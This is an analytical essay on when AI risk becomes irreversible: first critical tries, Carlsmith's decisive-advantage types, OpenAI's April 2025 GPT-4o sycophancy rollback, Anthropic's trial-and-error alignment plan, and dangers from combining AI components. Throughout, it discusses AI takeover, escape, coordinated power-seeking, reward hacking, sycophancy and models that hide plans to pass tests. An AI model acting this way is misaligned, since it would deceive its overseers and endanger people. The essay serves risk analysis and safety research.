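- France began building the Maginot Line in 1929 and left a gap at the Ardennes forest, because its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week. They thought this would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 Germany got through quickly enough to defeat France. Its battalions crossed one after another, but France could not use what it learned from the first to rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

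The Viking case bears most directly on plans to correct AI after deployment, because an error could disable the means of correction they rely on, such as retraining, monitoring or an off switch. The French case shows that pace can determine whether a particular error is fatal, even if slow progress can't guarantee that every error will be repairable. If the forest had held up the German army for a month, France could have moved its troops and closed the gap in its line.

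These cases are weak evidence of how likely AI is to fail. Barak objects that the book discusses reactor and spacecraft accidents but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. Yudkowsky would reply that NASA understood space far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI, and that the change from a test chamber to space is small compared with the change from today's AI to superintelligence. He may be right, but the spacecraft cases alone can't support that judgement about AI.

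Yudkowsky also says he has never claimed that people can learn nothing from weaker systems. In 2022 Christiano accused him of switching between two claims, that alignment must work on the first critical try and that experiments before it teach nothing. The 2026 post separates the two. Earlier probes helped Mars Observer get almost to Mars, but didn't help enough. The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from weak AI carry over to strong AI.

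### What makes a try critical

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the idea of a first critical try and pointed out that having only one chance isn't alarming in itself. When you drink from a new bottle of water, you have one chance to be right that nobody has poisoned it, but poison is so unlikely that you don't worry. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough. The worry about AI therefore also depends on failure being reasonably likely, and on practice with weaker systems not teaching people enough to prevent it.

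Carlsmith then tied the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one or more AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Before AI systems have that advantage, any takeover attempt would fail. The first critical try comes when they gain it, because from then on people are safe from takeover only if the systems don't try. Carlsmith noted that people won't necessarily know when they have reached this point.

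Getting the first try right may not be enough, because developers may go on to build stronger systems. Suppose each new generation of systems has a 2% chance of causing an irreparable disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 30 generations is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the risk starts at 2% but halves with each generation, the chance of never having a disaster is about 96%, however many generations follow. Long-run safety therefore depends on whether each success greatly reduces the risk from the next generation, for example because an aligned AI helps to align its successors.

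### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguished four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. They differ in how many AIs are needed and whether those AIs work together, which affects whether the first critical try happens at a specific time.

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | What has to happen | Does the first try have a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without other AIs' help | It tries | Yes, in principle |
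| Coordination | Several agents that are able to coordinate | They all join the attempt | Yes, in principle, but it may be the date they became able to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents, even if they act separately | They all seek power within a short period | Only if one first decides how long "short" is |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents, even if they act separately | They all seek power over a longer period, and people don't recover in between | Probably not a useful one |

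A unilateral advantage, where one AI becomes strong enough to win alone, comes closest to what most people imagine. Carlsmith thinks people should try to stop any single AI from reaching this point by keeping power spread out and defences strong. This would be hard if an AI could quickly copy or improve itself, or started far ahead of the rest. Since the advantage is relative to the world's defences, an AI could also gain it without improving if those defences got worse, for example during a war.

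Preventing a unilateral advantage may produce a coordination advantage. To keep a superintelligent agent in check, people may need other agents to defend computer networks, supervise its work and run a military that can match one run by AI. If these agents are the only thing stopping it, all of them together can probably overpower everyone else. They would need to coordinate to do so, and Carlsmith suggests denying them private channels of communication, though he doubts that this would stop highly superintelligent agents. He also suggests relying less on AI agents, for instance by using AI tools that don't pursue goals and technology that humans can verify. The first critical try could still happen on a particular day, but that might be the day somebody connected two existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if the safety plan is for superintelligences to police one another, people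 will still get only one chance to find out whether it works.

Short-term correlation doesn't require AIs to communicate. If success required them all to act at exactly the same moment, Carlsmith thinks they would be very unlikely to do so without coordination. The longer the period in which they can act, the easier it is for something to prompt them all. A war or natural disaster could improve many AIs' chances of success at the same time. One AI's attempt could also lead others to join in, because it has weakened human defences, they fear a crackdown if it fails, or they want a share if it succeeds.

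Barak accepts part of this view in a comment, evidently his, in the LessWrong discussion of his response to the book. He writes that if AI systems become deeply integrated into infrastructure and then all turn malicious at once, they could do any amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction. He still expects a continuous series of models, with no single day on which everything is at stake. The two positions are compatible. Suppose that in 2031 the AIs in use could overwhelm people only if they all acted within the same hour. By 2033, acting within the same week would be enough, and by 2035, within the same three months. Each of these years could be called the first critical try, depending on how much correlation between the AIs' actions one thinks is plausible.

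Long-term correlation makes the date even less clear. People have more time to contain one AI before the next causes trouble, so Carlsmith thinks this kind of advantage is easier to avoid than the short-term kind. But whether they recover depends on how quickly they act. Suppose that ten AIs a year escape their developers' control and each takes about five weeks to contain. On average, about one is at large at any time. If containment takes six months, the average rises to five. If people can't handle five at once, the backlog may keep growing until they lose control. This can happen without the AIs becoming more capable or escaping more often. People could have contained any one of them alone, so it makes little sense to call a particular escape the critical one.

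An actor with a decisive advantage won't necessarily use it. Carlsmith observes that no human today could take over the world without other people's help, but that large groups may already be able to take over a country if all their members tried. He asks how much people's sense of safety depends on trusting those groups' motives, how much depends on other things, and whether those other things would also apply to AI.

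### Three different dates

The point of no return, when people can no longer prevent an AI takeover, may differ from both the date AI becomes able to take over and the date it does. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in "The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over" (2020) that people trying to reduce the risk should plan around the day they can no longer reduce it much, which may come well before a takeover.

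Yudkowsky and Soares effectively treat the first and third dates as the same. They put the point of no return at the moment when any collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself. This is reasonable if people could stop the AIs until that moment and could do nothing afterwards, but either date can come first.

The point of no return can come before any AI is able to take over, because preventive measures take time. Suppose that an AI could first take over in January 2035, that only an international agreement could stop developers from building it, and that governments need three years to negotiate and enforce one. If they haven't started by January 2032, it is too late. If they could do it in one year, they would have until January 2034. An engineer who could switch the system off might have until the last day. The point of no return therefore differs from person to person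 and depends on institutions as well as AI.

The book's definition also allows for an earlier loss of control. In the version quoted in the discussion of Barak's response, Before is when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and After is when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. An AI that can resist changes to its goals but can't yet kill everyone fits neither description. People would have lost one way of correcting it, as the Viking engineers did with their lander, but they might still be able to shut it down.

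The point of no return can also come later than the ability to take over, or never come. For example, an AI might be able to take over in March by exploiting a weakness in many computer networks, but not want to. In June, engineers fix the weakness for unrelated reasons, and the AI could no longer win. People have passed a critical try without knowing it. They could not have undone a failure in March, and only the AI's motives prevented one.

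Crunch time doesn't follow from any of these dates. After the point of no return, people can no longer influence whether AI takes over, but the decisions that matter most may be bunched just before that point or spread over the previous thirty years.

### An irreversible change without a clear date

An AI's chance of taking over successfully might rise from 1% to 95% over several years, and there is no obvious percentage at which a critical try begins. One participant in the discussion of Barak's response suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance might try anyway, if it expects stronger AIs to come later and thinks this is its best opportunity.

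Early attempts of this kind would usually fail and warn people, but any of them could succeed. If three AIs each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27%. If misaligned AIs are patient instead, people may see very little before the attempt that works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect any clear disaster to come from a much weaker AI, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might say they needed to build better AI faster to defend against pandemics.

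A system could also become dangerous before its release, while developers are using it privately, or afterwards, when its owners change it. This could happen even without any change to the AIs, if the people who used to contain escaped ones can no longer keep up. A safety check on release day could therefore come too late or too early.

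## The view that gradual progress leaves time to correct mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that lessons from weak AI will fail on strong AI, however slowly it arrives. Some people who expect gradual progress are more hopeful. They argue that if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse, so people can see what went wrong and fix it in the next system. Without a single decisive moment, no one release would have to be perfect.

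### Learning from one system to the next

Boaz Barak defended this position in the discussion of his response to the book. He imagines a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the one before. Early in the series, a failure means that text planted in a document tricks a model into leaking private data. Much later, a failure could kill everyone, but there are many steps in between. In hacking, for example, AI might match a top human expert of 2025, then a top team, then the best-equipped governments, and defenders would be using AI too. At each step, developers only have to apply what they learned from earlier models to the next one.

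Barak's critics think the last step is a different kind of problem, because stopping models from giving out drug recipes may teach people little about an AI that could take over if it tried. Barak replies that such an AI would surprise people only if earlier models had hidden their aims, cared about nothing except takeover and left the attempt to their successors. He expects that any tendency to deceive would change gradually between generations, so people would see it in models too weak to do much harm. He also doubts that a safety method that works would fail completely after one more short training run, as happens in the book's story.

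Barak claims that if things go badly, the harm will grow over a series of failures before any of them could cause extinction. Gradual progress therefore gives people warnings, but they still have to act on them, and Barak doesn't predict that they will succeed. He thinks today's alignment methods won't be good enough for much stronger systems, and that people may see one failure after another and still not deal with the cause.

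One critic replied that failures may become more likely instead of more severe. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an enormous disaster, its successor has a one-in-10,000 chance, and the next has a one-in-100 chance. Progress is smooth, but people will probably see no disaster from any of the three. The pattern probably depends on the type of failure. Bad advice and data leaks can be minor or severe, whereas an AI that waits until it can win may cause no minor failures beforehand to warn people.

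A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the phrase "first critical try". The commenter argued that developers will have aligned, or failed to align, many general AI systems before one can overpower humanity, so the attempt to align that one would be better called a last try. It would also be only partly humanity's try, because AI would have helped to build the system. This is a fair point about how much practice people will get. That practice should make failure less likely, but it wouldn't make a failure any easier to repair.

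### Who does the work, and when

Gradual progress would also change who works on alignment. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in 2022 that in a fast takeoff the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand. Most of the relevant research would come from the few people already worried about catastrophe. In a slow takeoff, many more people would work on alignment because weaker systems would already show many of the same problems and companies would have commercial reasons to fix them.

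Shlegeris concluded that people working early should look for the problems that industry won't solve by default. For example, he expected companies to use AI to help evaluate other AI without being persuaded to, because the idea is obvious. Early theorists could still work out where such methods fail. He described this as a collaboration across time with later researchers, who would be more numerous but might not be cautious enough.

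Two replies to his post question how much that later work would help. One gives the hypothetical example of engineers who get a self-driving car to drive well with 1,001 separate patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. Neither the patches nor the habit of patching would help anyone align a more general system. The other reply points out that some work, such as writing textbooks and persuading sceptics, takes years however many people do it. Even a long takeoff would be too short if safety research needed one more year than it lasted.

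Some people have argued that takeoff should start sooner because it would then be more likely to be gradual. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. Rose Hadshar and Lintz reconstruct the reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), though neither fully accepts it. They grant that a slow takeoff would be safer still if it started later, but give two reasons why a takeoff that starts soon is more likely to be slow.

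- In 2023 there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and most of them said they took AI risk seriously. They might find it easier to agree to slow down than a larger and more varied group would later.
- Waiting could create a "compute overhang", a stock of chips and money that developers could suddenly use for much larger training runs. Using computing power as it becomes available makes such jumps less likely.

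The argument also depends on time during takeoff being more valuable than time before it, for much the same reasons that Tyre and Stein-Perlman gave. A commenter on the post estimated that a pause gains about six months now but loses three later. On those figures, hurrying is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month now. Another commenter thought it was ten times as valuable for alignment research, but both commenters' figures are guesses.

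Companies may also have little control over the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is fast anyway, hurrying will have shortened the time before it without making takeoff any slower. A person can therefore believe that repeated correction works and still want AI development to go more slowly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to correct a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

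OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each, it tested many small adjustments separately and combined them in a single model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Changing their relative weights changes how the model behaves.

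The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

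OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI based its decision on the favourable numbers instead.

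The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended roughly five days after the rollout began.

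OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It would give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effects to be subtle. In a 2025 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison, who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

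This was close to what defenders of gradual progress hope for. People noticed the failure within days, the company still had the old model, and it learned something it could use in later releases. But this failure was easy to notice. Users in the trial liked the faulty model, so a milder version of the fault might have passed every check and stayed in use. Sycophancy also wasn't new in April, as people had already described ChatGPT reinforcing users' delusions. Concern continued after the rollback, and in July Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's statements with its actions, prompted by an article about chatbot answers that sent people "spiraling".

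Failures that society can survive may still hurt many people. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had made a harmful decision because of the update, that would have been 5,000 people.

### Faults that correction leaves behind

A reply to Shlegeris's post argues that gradual progress may not make the danger more obvious, because companies fix the problems that customers notice. Facebook, for example, had a reason to change its news feed when people disliked how it chased clicks. A feed that shows people only opinions they share is harder to complain about, because each user's own feed looks fine to them, though they can still see what it does to others. The effects most likely to last are those that nobody notices or traces back to the feed. Similarly, training AI on human approval rewards it for looking good to the people who judge it, whether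 or not it has done what they wanted.

Shlegeris expected people to notice that widely used systems were slightly misaligned, partly through first-hand experience, and expected small catastrophes to make the risk of a takeover more obvious. That may well happen, but people could become much more worried about AI in general and still not know what is wrong with the model they are using if its faults are hidden.

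Test results can overstate how many of a model's faults have been fixed. Suppose a model has 100 faults, 80 of them visible to tests, and each round of testing and retraining removes half of the visible faults that remain. After five rounds, an average of 2.5 visible faults remain, a fall of 97%. The 20 hidden faults also remain, so the total has fallen by only about 78%, and almost all the remaining faults are hidden.

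The model is still much better than it was. But if one fix in ten only teaches it to hide a fault, about eight visible faults become hidden ones, and the number of hidden faults rises from 20 to nearly 28. The total still falls by about 70%, but that matters little if the hidden faults are the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* defends a plan based on trial and error but takes this problem seriously. Developers would train a model and look for signs of misalignment in many ways, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If they found such signs, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. The essay warns that repeating this loop many times could select a model that evades the tests.

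How serious this is depends on how good and varied the tests are and how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose each test independently catches 70% of misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one, and developers keep training new models until one passes every test. The table gives the chance that the model they accept is misaligned.

| Share of trained models that are misaligned | With two tests | With six tests |
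|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 90% | 7% |

Developers won't know which row applies to them, but repeated failures are evidence of a high misalignment rate. Ten consecutive misaligned models are more than 900 times as likely if 99% of models come out misaligned as if 50% do. So if a model passes after a long run of failures, developers should trust it less than one that passed at the first attempt. Real tests are also less independent than the six assumed here. If they all rely on the model's written reasoning, for example, a model that keeps its plans out of that reasoning may pass every test.

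The argument that correction favours hidden faults is much weaker when developers fix causes instead of symptoms. If a badly designed coding task rewards cheating, redesigning the task can remove both the cheating that testers saw and the cheating they missed. Punishing the model only when testers catch it cheating may teach it to cheat more carefully. Anthropic says it found signs that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and that it reduced the cheating by adjusting the training.

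It also helps if developers have many different tests and need few attempts. Anthropic thinks that with excellent versions of all the methods it lists, developers might repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the tests much, but that with only two or three methods, a handful of repetitions could be too many. To check the tests, it suggests having researchers who know all of them deliberately build a misaligned model that can pass. If the researchers succeed, the tests need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in ways they didn't try.

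All this assumes AI about as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects both alignment and the detection of misalignment to get harder once AI reasons much better than people do, because it might get round the tests in ways no human would think of. It hopes developers will by then have aligned human-level systems that can help with the research. Trial and error would therefore have to make human-level systems trustworthy enough to help with the next stage.

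### Whether corrections can keep up

Gradual progress makes AI safe only if people can see failures, survive them and correct them faster than the systems change. OpenAI met all three conditions when it released a faulty model update in April 2025. It noticed the problem within a few days, no single bad answer threatened society as a whole, and restoring the old model took far less time than the roughly ten weeks between major updates.

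But restoring an old model is only a temporary correction. To stop the fault from returning, a developer has to understand it and build a test that catches it. If that takes six months and updates come out every ten weeks, two more will come out before the test is ready. If AI speeds up research so much that updates come out every two weeks, a dozen will. Gradual progress from each model to the next doesn't help much if a dozen models come out between noticing a fault and being able to prevent it.

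Safety research could speed up as well, but it may also help make AI more capable. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that researchers have to understand an AI better to control what it aims at, and that they can use the same understanding to make it more powerful. If someone else can quickly turn each discovery into a stronger system, alignment "will always be in catch-up mode". GPT-4o's developers didn't have this problem when they withdrew the April update, because they could switch back to a better-behaved model without discovering anything new.

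Returning to older methods also gets harder as people come to depend on AI. A hospital can go back after using an AI system for a week, but after five years the staff who knew the old methods may have left, and the hospital may keep a system it knows is faulty because it can no longer work without one. One critic of the hopeful view also expects competition to keep pushing everyone forward in a gradual takeoff, with no alarm clear enough to make them stop.

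## The view that danger builds up unnoticed as parts are combined and replaced

Boaz Barak and his critics disagree about how much developers can learn from one model before the next arrives, but both sides are thinking of a series of models. Many AI products in use contain much more than a model, and their owners replace the parts at different times. Some researchers worry that these changes could make a product, or a network of products, dangerous without any release, failed test or accident to show when it happened.

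### The argument in five steps

1. Working AI products are composite systems.
2. The parts change at different times, and often they have different owners.
3. Each change is small and passes its own check.
4. What the product can do, and what it can reach, depends on all the parts together.
5. The product can therefore become dangerous even though no single change made it so.

Developers have practical and economic reasons to build products from parts. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the example of a self-driving car that talks to its passengers, which needs separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and language understanding. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.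 They expect a market in which many specialised agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using tools) work alongside software that sends each task to the right agent.

Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier to connect one company's product to another's tools and agents. A firm might rent its model from one supplier and its search tool from a second, and send some work to a third supplier's agent. Any of these suppliers could update its part without the others testing the result.

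The third step is the weakest. Someone who tested the whole product after every change, on tasks hard enough to reveal the danger, would probably notice it. So the argument works only if the checks fall short, for example by covering only the part that changed, comparing the product only with its previous version, or using tasks that are too easy.

The conclusion is also only that a product *can* become dangerous. Owners add safeguards as well as abilities, so the changes may cancel out. Suppose each of 20 changes is equally likely to raise or lower the danger by one unit. The total will usually end up within about four or five units of where it started. If three in four changes raise the danger, it rises by ten units on average. Expecting danger to build up therefore requires a reason to think that most changes increase it.

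### A coding assistant that changes five times

Suppose a software company starts using a coding assistant in January. At first the assistant gets each step of a task right 90% of the time. Over the year, five people or companies each change one thing.

| Month | Change | Who makes it | Steps done correctly | 20-step tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None (starting version) | – | 90% | 12% |
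| March | A better model | The model's developer | 93% | 23% |
| April | A second model that reviews the code | The company's engineers | 95% | 36% |
| June | Memory of earlier tasks | The assistant's maker | 97% | 54% |
| August | Permission to run commands on the company's systems | An administrator | 98% | 67% |
| October | A connection to another firm's testing agent | A project manager | 99% | 82% |

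The last column assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that steps succeed or fail independently, so the chance of finishing is the per-step figure raised to the 20th power. No single change improves the per-step figure by more than three percentage points, but by October the assistant finishes nearly seven times as many long tasks as in January.

Suppose that breaking into another company's network also takes 20 steps, and that the firm would consider the assistant dangerous once it could do this more than half the time. The assistant passes 50% in June, when its maker adds memory. Memory alone would not have been enough, because adding the same two percentage points to the January version's success rate on each step would have raised its success rate on the whole task from 12% to only 19%.

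How large the improvement looks depends on the length of the test tasks. On five-step tasks, the assistant's success rate rises from 59% to 95% over the year, which looks like ordinary product improvement. On 100-step tasks, it rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%, so success goes from practically impossible to fairly common.

Whether a change counts as small also depends on how one measures it. The October change adds only one percentage point to the share of correct steps, but it halves the number of mistakes. Every change cuts mistakes by more than a quarter, and over the year they fall tenfold. The changes in this example look minor partly because the company is tracking the share of correct steps when it should be tracking mistakes.

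The steps of a real task are not independent. An assistant may get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it understood the task at the start. If every task went entirely right or entirely wrong, the January version would already finish 90% of long tasks, and the later changes would matter much less. Assistants can also notice their mistakes and try again. The table shows how small improvements can add up to a large one, but real products won't necessarily follow its figures.

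The reviewing model raises a similar problem. If it is a copy of the model that writes the code, it may overlook the same mistakes that model makes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents fail together, people can mistake this for genuine agreement, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion and none reports a problem. A reviewer that missed one in ten forbidden actions, independently of the coding model's errors, would still stop most forbidden actions. But a reviewer with the same blind spot as the coding model might stop none, and the review would then make the company more confident without making it safer.

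The table also leaves out access. Giving the assistant permission to run commands adds only one point to its reliability, but before August a person had to run each command and could refuse. From October, the assistant can also send information to another firm. In terms of access, the last two changes are the most important, although they add the least to the per-step figure.

### Two safe parts that are dangerous together

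Some dangers appear only when two parts are combined. In July, an engineer pastes a password into a task, and the assistant stores it in memory. This does no harm while the assistant has no way to send anything out of the company. The connection to the outside agent would also be harmless if the assistant had no secrets to pass on. Once the assistant has both the password and the connection, it can send the password out of the company.

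Both owners could have checked their own changes honestly. In June, the assistant's maker correctly confirmed that nothing in memory could leave the company. In October, the project manager confirmed that the connection was secure, but relied on a description of the assistant written before it had memory.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this argument. It starts with a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule lists capabilities that must be present together and what they make possible. The closure of the set is everything the system can reach. It is found by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

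Spera's theorem is that joining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. His proof uses only three things. Let *a* be the stored password, *b* the outside connection and *f* the forbidden leak, with one rule, that *a* and *b* together make *f* possible. Then:

- closure of {*a*} = {*a*}
- closure of {*b*} = {*b*}
- closure of {*a*, *b*} = {*a*, *b*, *f*}

The result depends on some rules needing several capabilities together. If every rule needed only one capability, anything the combined system could reach, one of its two halves could also reach, so joining two safe sets would always be safe.

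Spera accepts that the mathematics is not new. Security specialists, for example, have known for decades that people can combine harmless permissions to get access they shouldn't have. He also has a commercial interest, since he holds a provisional patent on the method. But the theorem is correct, and it shows that where rules of this kind exist, checking the parts separately can't guarantee that the whole is safe, however carefully people do it.

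We can't infer from the theorem how often a combination will be dangerous. Spera analysed 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like the one in his example of an AI travel agent that needs both a price and a visa check to book a flight. The figure also comes largely from an automatic method of identifying these steps, and Spera had not yet repeated the analysis on two further collections, though he planned to.

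Checking the whole system is easy in Spera's model. Given the full list of rules, a computer can find everything the system can reach in time roughly proportional to the list's length. But nobody has such a list for a real product, particularly one containing a general-purpose model, which may combine two tools in a way that neither tool's maker thought of. The check also applies to only one version of the system. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a follow-up that translates the model into an existing logic language, notes that any change to the structure in the original framework requires redoing the whole calculation. Replacing a component would therefore invalidate the previous approval, even if the new part had passed its own tests.

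Spera's model also leaves out safeguards. Capabilities in it only add to one another, so removing something from a safe system always leaves it safe. In a real product, some parts limit what others can do. If the software company removed the reviewing model, the assistant might become more dangerous.

### A vague boundary or an unobserved one

When people say that there was no moment at which a system became dangerous, they may mean that the boundary between safe and dangerous is vague, or that it is sharp but nobody saw the system cross it.

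The sorites, an old philosophical puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap, is about vague boundaries. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if you keep going you end up with a single grain, which clearly isn't one. The coding assistant's success rate on long tasks has no sharp boundary either. The firm could reasonably have drawn its line at 45% or 60% instead of 50%, and no further measurement would show which was right.

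A vague boundary between safe and dangerous systems still leaves clear cases on both sides. An assistant that almost never finishes a harmful task is different from one that usually does, even if nobody can say exactly where the difference begins. This is easy to forget when changes arrive one at a time, and a manager who approves each version because it is hardly different from the last acceptable one can eventually approve a dangerous one.

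The password leak first became possible at a specific minute in October, when the project manager turned on the connection, and an engineer could later find that minute in the logs. People missed the danger because they weren't looking at the two parts together.

Better tests and records can find a boundary that is sharp but unobserved. If the boundary is vague, more testing can show roughly where a system is, but somebody still has to choose a limit, as governments do with speed limits, and should probably set it well on the safe side.

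The claim that no single change made the product dangerous is also more accurate for some kinds of boundary than others. It fairly describes the slow rise in the success rate, but it is less accurate for the leak, because turning on the connection to the outside agent did make the difference. If the company had instead connected the agent in June and added memory in October, adding memory would have made the difference. Both parts were necessary, so it is a mistake to blame only the one added last.

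Drexler mostly describes vague boundaries, with "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe general agents, or between agents and systems that aren't agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. Such a patchwork "may lack a clear moment of arrival", and people may also fail to recognise it at first. It could form gradually, as the network gains skills. It could also form suddenly, on a definite date even if nobody noticed, if somebody introduces better software for dividing tasks among the agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that the group can do routinely but no member can do alone. If the change is continuous, they would also track how fast the group's abilities are growing, because a fixed threshold may not be enough.

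### What could go wrong

The writers who have shaped this view worry about different things, and a test that would catch one danger may be useless against another.

Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each for a limited kind of task, including the development of new services. AI could then improve very quickly through the separate activities that make up AI research, without any single system improving itself. He worries that services might interact and together behave like an agent with aims nobody intended. He also thinks people could use them to do harm, or to build dangerous agents deliberately. But much of his report argues that a collection of services would be safer than one all-purpose agent, so he supports the premises of the composition argument more than its alarming conclusion. A later post, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, restates his ideas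 for large language models and still suggests that a superintelligent system might be a combination of several systems.

Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly about what a group of agents can do that no single agent can. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A divides up the work, B finds news and company filings, C extracts the figures, D writes code to analyse the trends, and A puts the results together. None of the four could do the analysis alone. A much larger group might become generally intelligent in the same way while developers were still testing its members one by one. People might even be part of it, doing narrow jobs for a system that sets its own objectives. The group could then gain enough resources to resist attempts to correct it.

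Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, focuses more on the pressures that act on whatever systems exist. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines companies adopting software that automates management. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and even their own boards are no longer sure whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people agree that something is badly wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

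Critch then varies the story so that companies automate engineering before management, or the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same, because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one AI system might therefore achieve little, since another would take over its role. He thinks reducing the competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate would also help.

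Competition is one reason the changes in a composite system might add up. Customers tend to want products that do more with less supervision, and a company that requires a person to approve every action may lose business to one that doesn't. But competition doesn't clearly lead to extinction. If each company's AI really did what its owners wanted, it would warn them that the water was running out, and rich companies could afford to protect it. Extinction is more plausible if owners gradually give up supervision because meetings with their AI managers slow them down, and if they can't find a way to agree with their rivals to stop.

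*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society, to the point of an existential catastrophe, as a natural result of present trends and incentives and without any single transformative advance in AI. No individual product would have to be dangerous, and every product might pass every safety test, because the harm would come from how much people had handed over to all of them.

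A gradual process of this kind could still end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. In its main example, AI takes over so much paid work that people can no longer afford what they need to survive. The final event would have a date, but most of the damage to society's resilience would have happened before it.

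All these accounts depend on trends continuing for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario, points out that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would have more time to notice what they were losing, although they might keep handing over work to the systems they already had.

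### Whether separate parts make AI easier to control

Having many parts can also be an advantage, although it is a problem in the composition argument. Drexler thinks that developers can test components both separately and together, and reuse the ones that have proved reliable. They can limit what information each component receives, how much computing power it has and whether it can change. He expects some combinations to behave badly in unexpected ways, but thinks avoiding them would be easier than confining one powerful agent that can modify itself.

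Tomašev and colleagues agree that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single large model, because overseers can't easily see what happens inside the model but can record and restrict the messages that pass between agents. For example, they could require agents that run code to go through a monitored gateway instead of directly calling agents that have access to data. This approach would deal with the stolen password quite well, since the company could keep both the memory and the outside connection and put a filter between them that blocks anything resembling a password.

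Spera's rules support this point too. If an outcome needs three capabilities together, removing any one of them prevents it. This helps less if there are many routes to the same outcome. The password might also leak through an email, a bug report or code that the company publishes, and the company would have to block each route.

Drexler's case is strongest when components stay the same after developers test them. In the coding assistant they keep changing, and the most important one is a general-purpose model whose possible uses nobody can list. Customers may also have different combinations of components. If the maker offers ten optional parts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the maker may have tested only a few.

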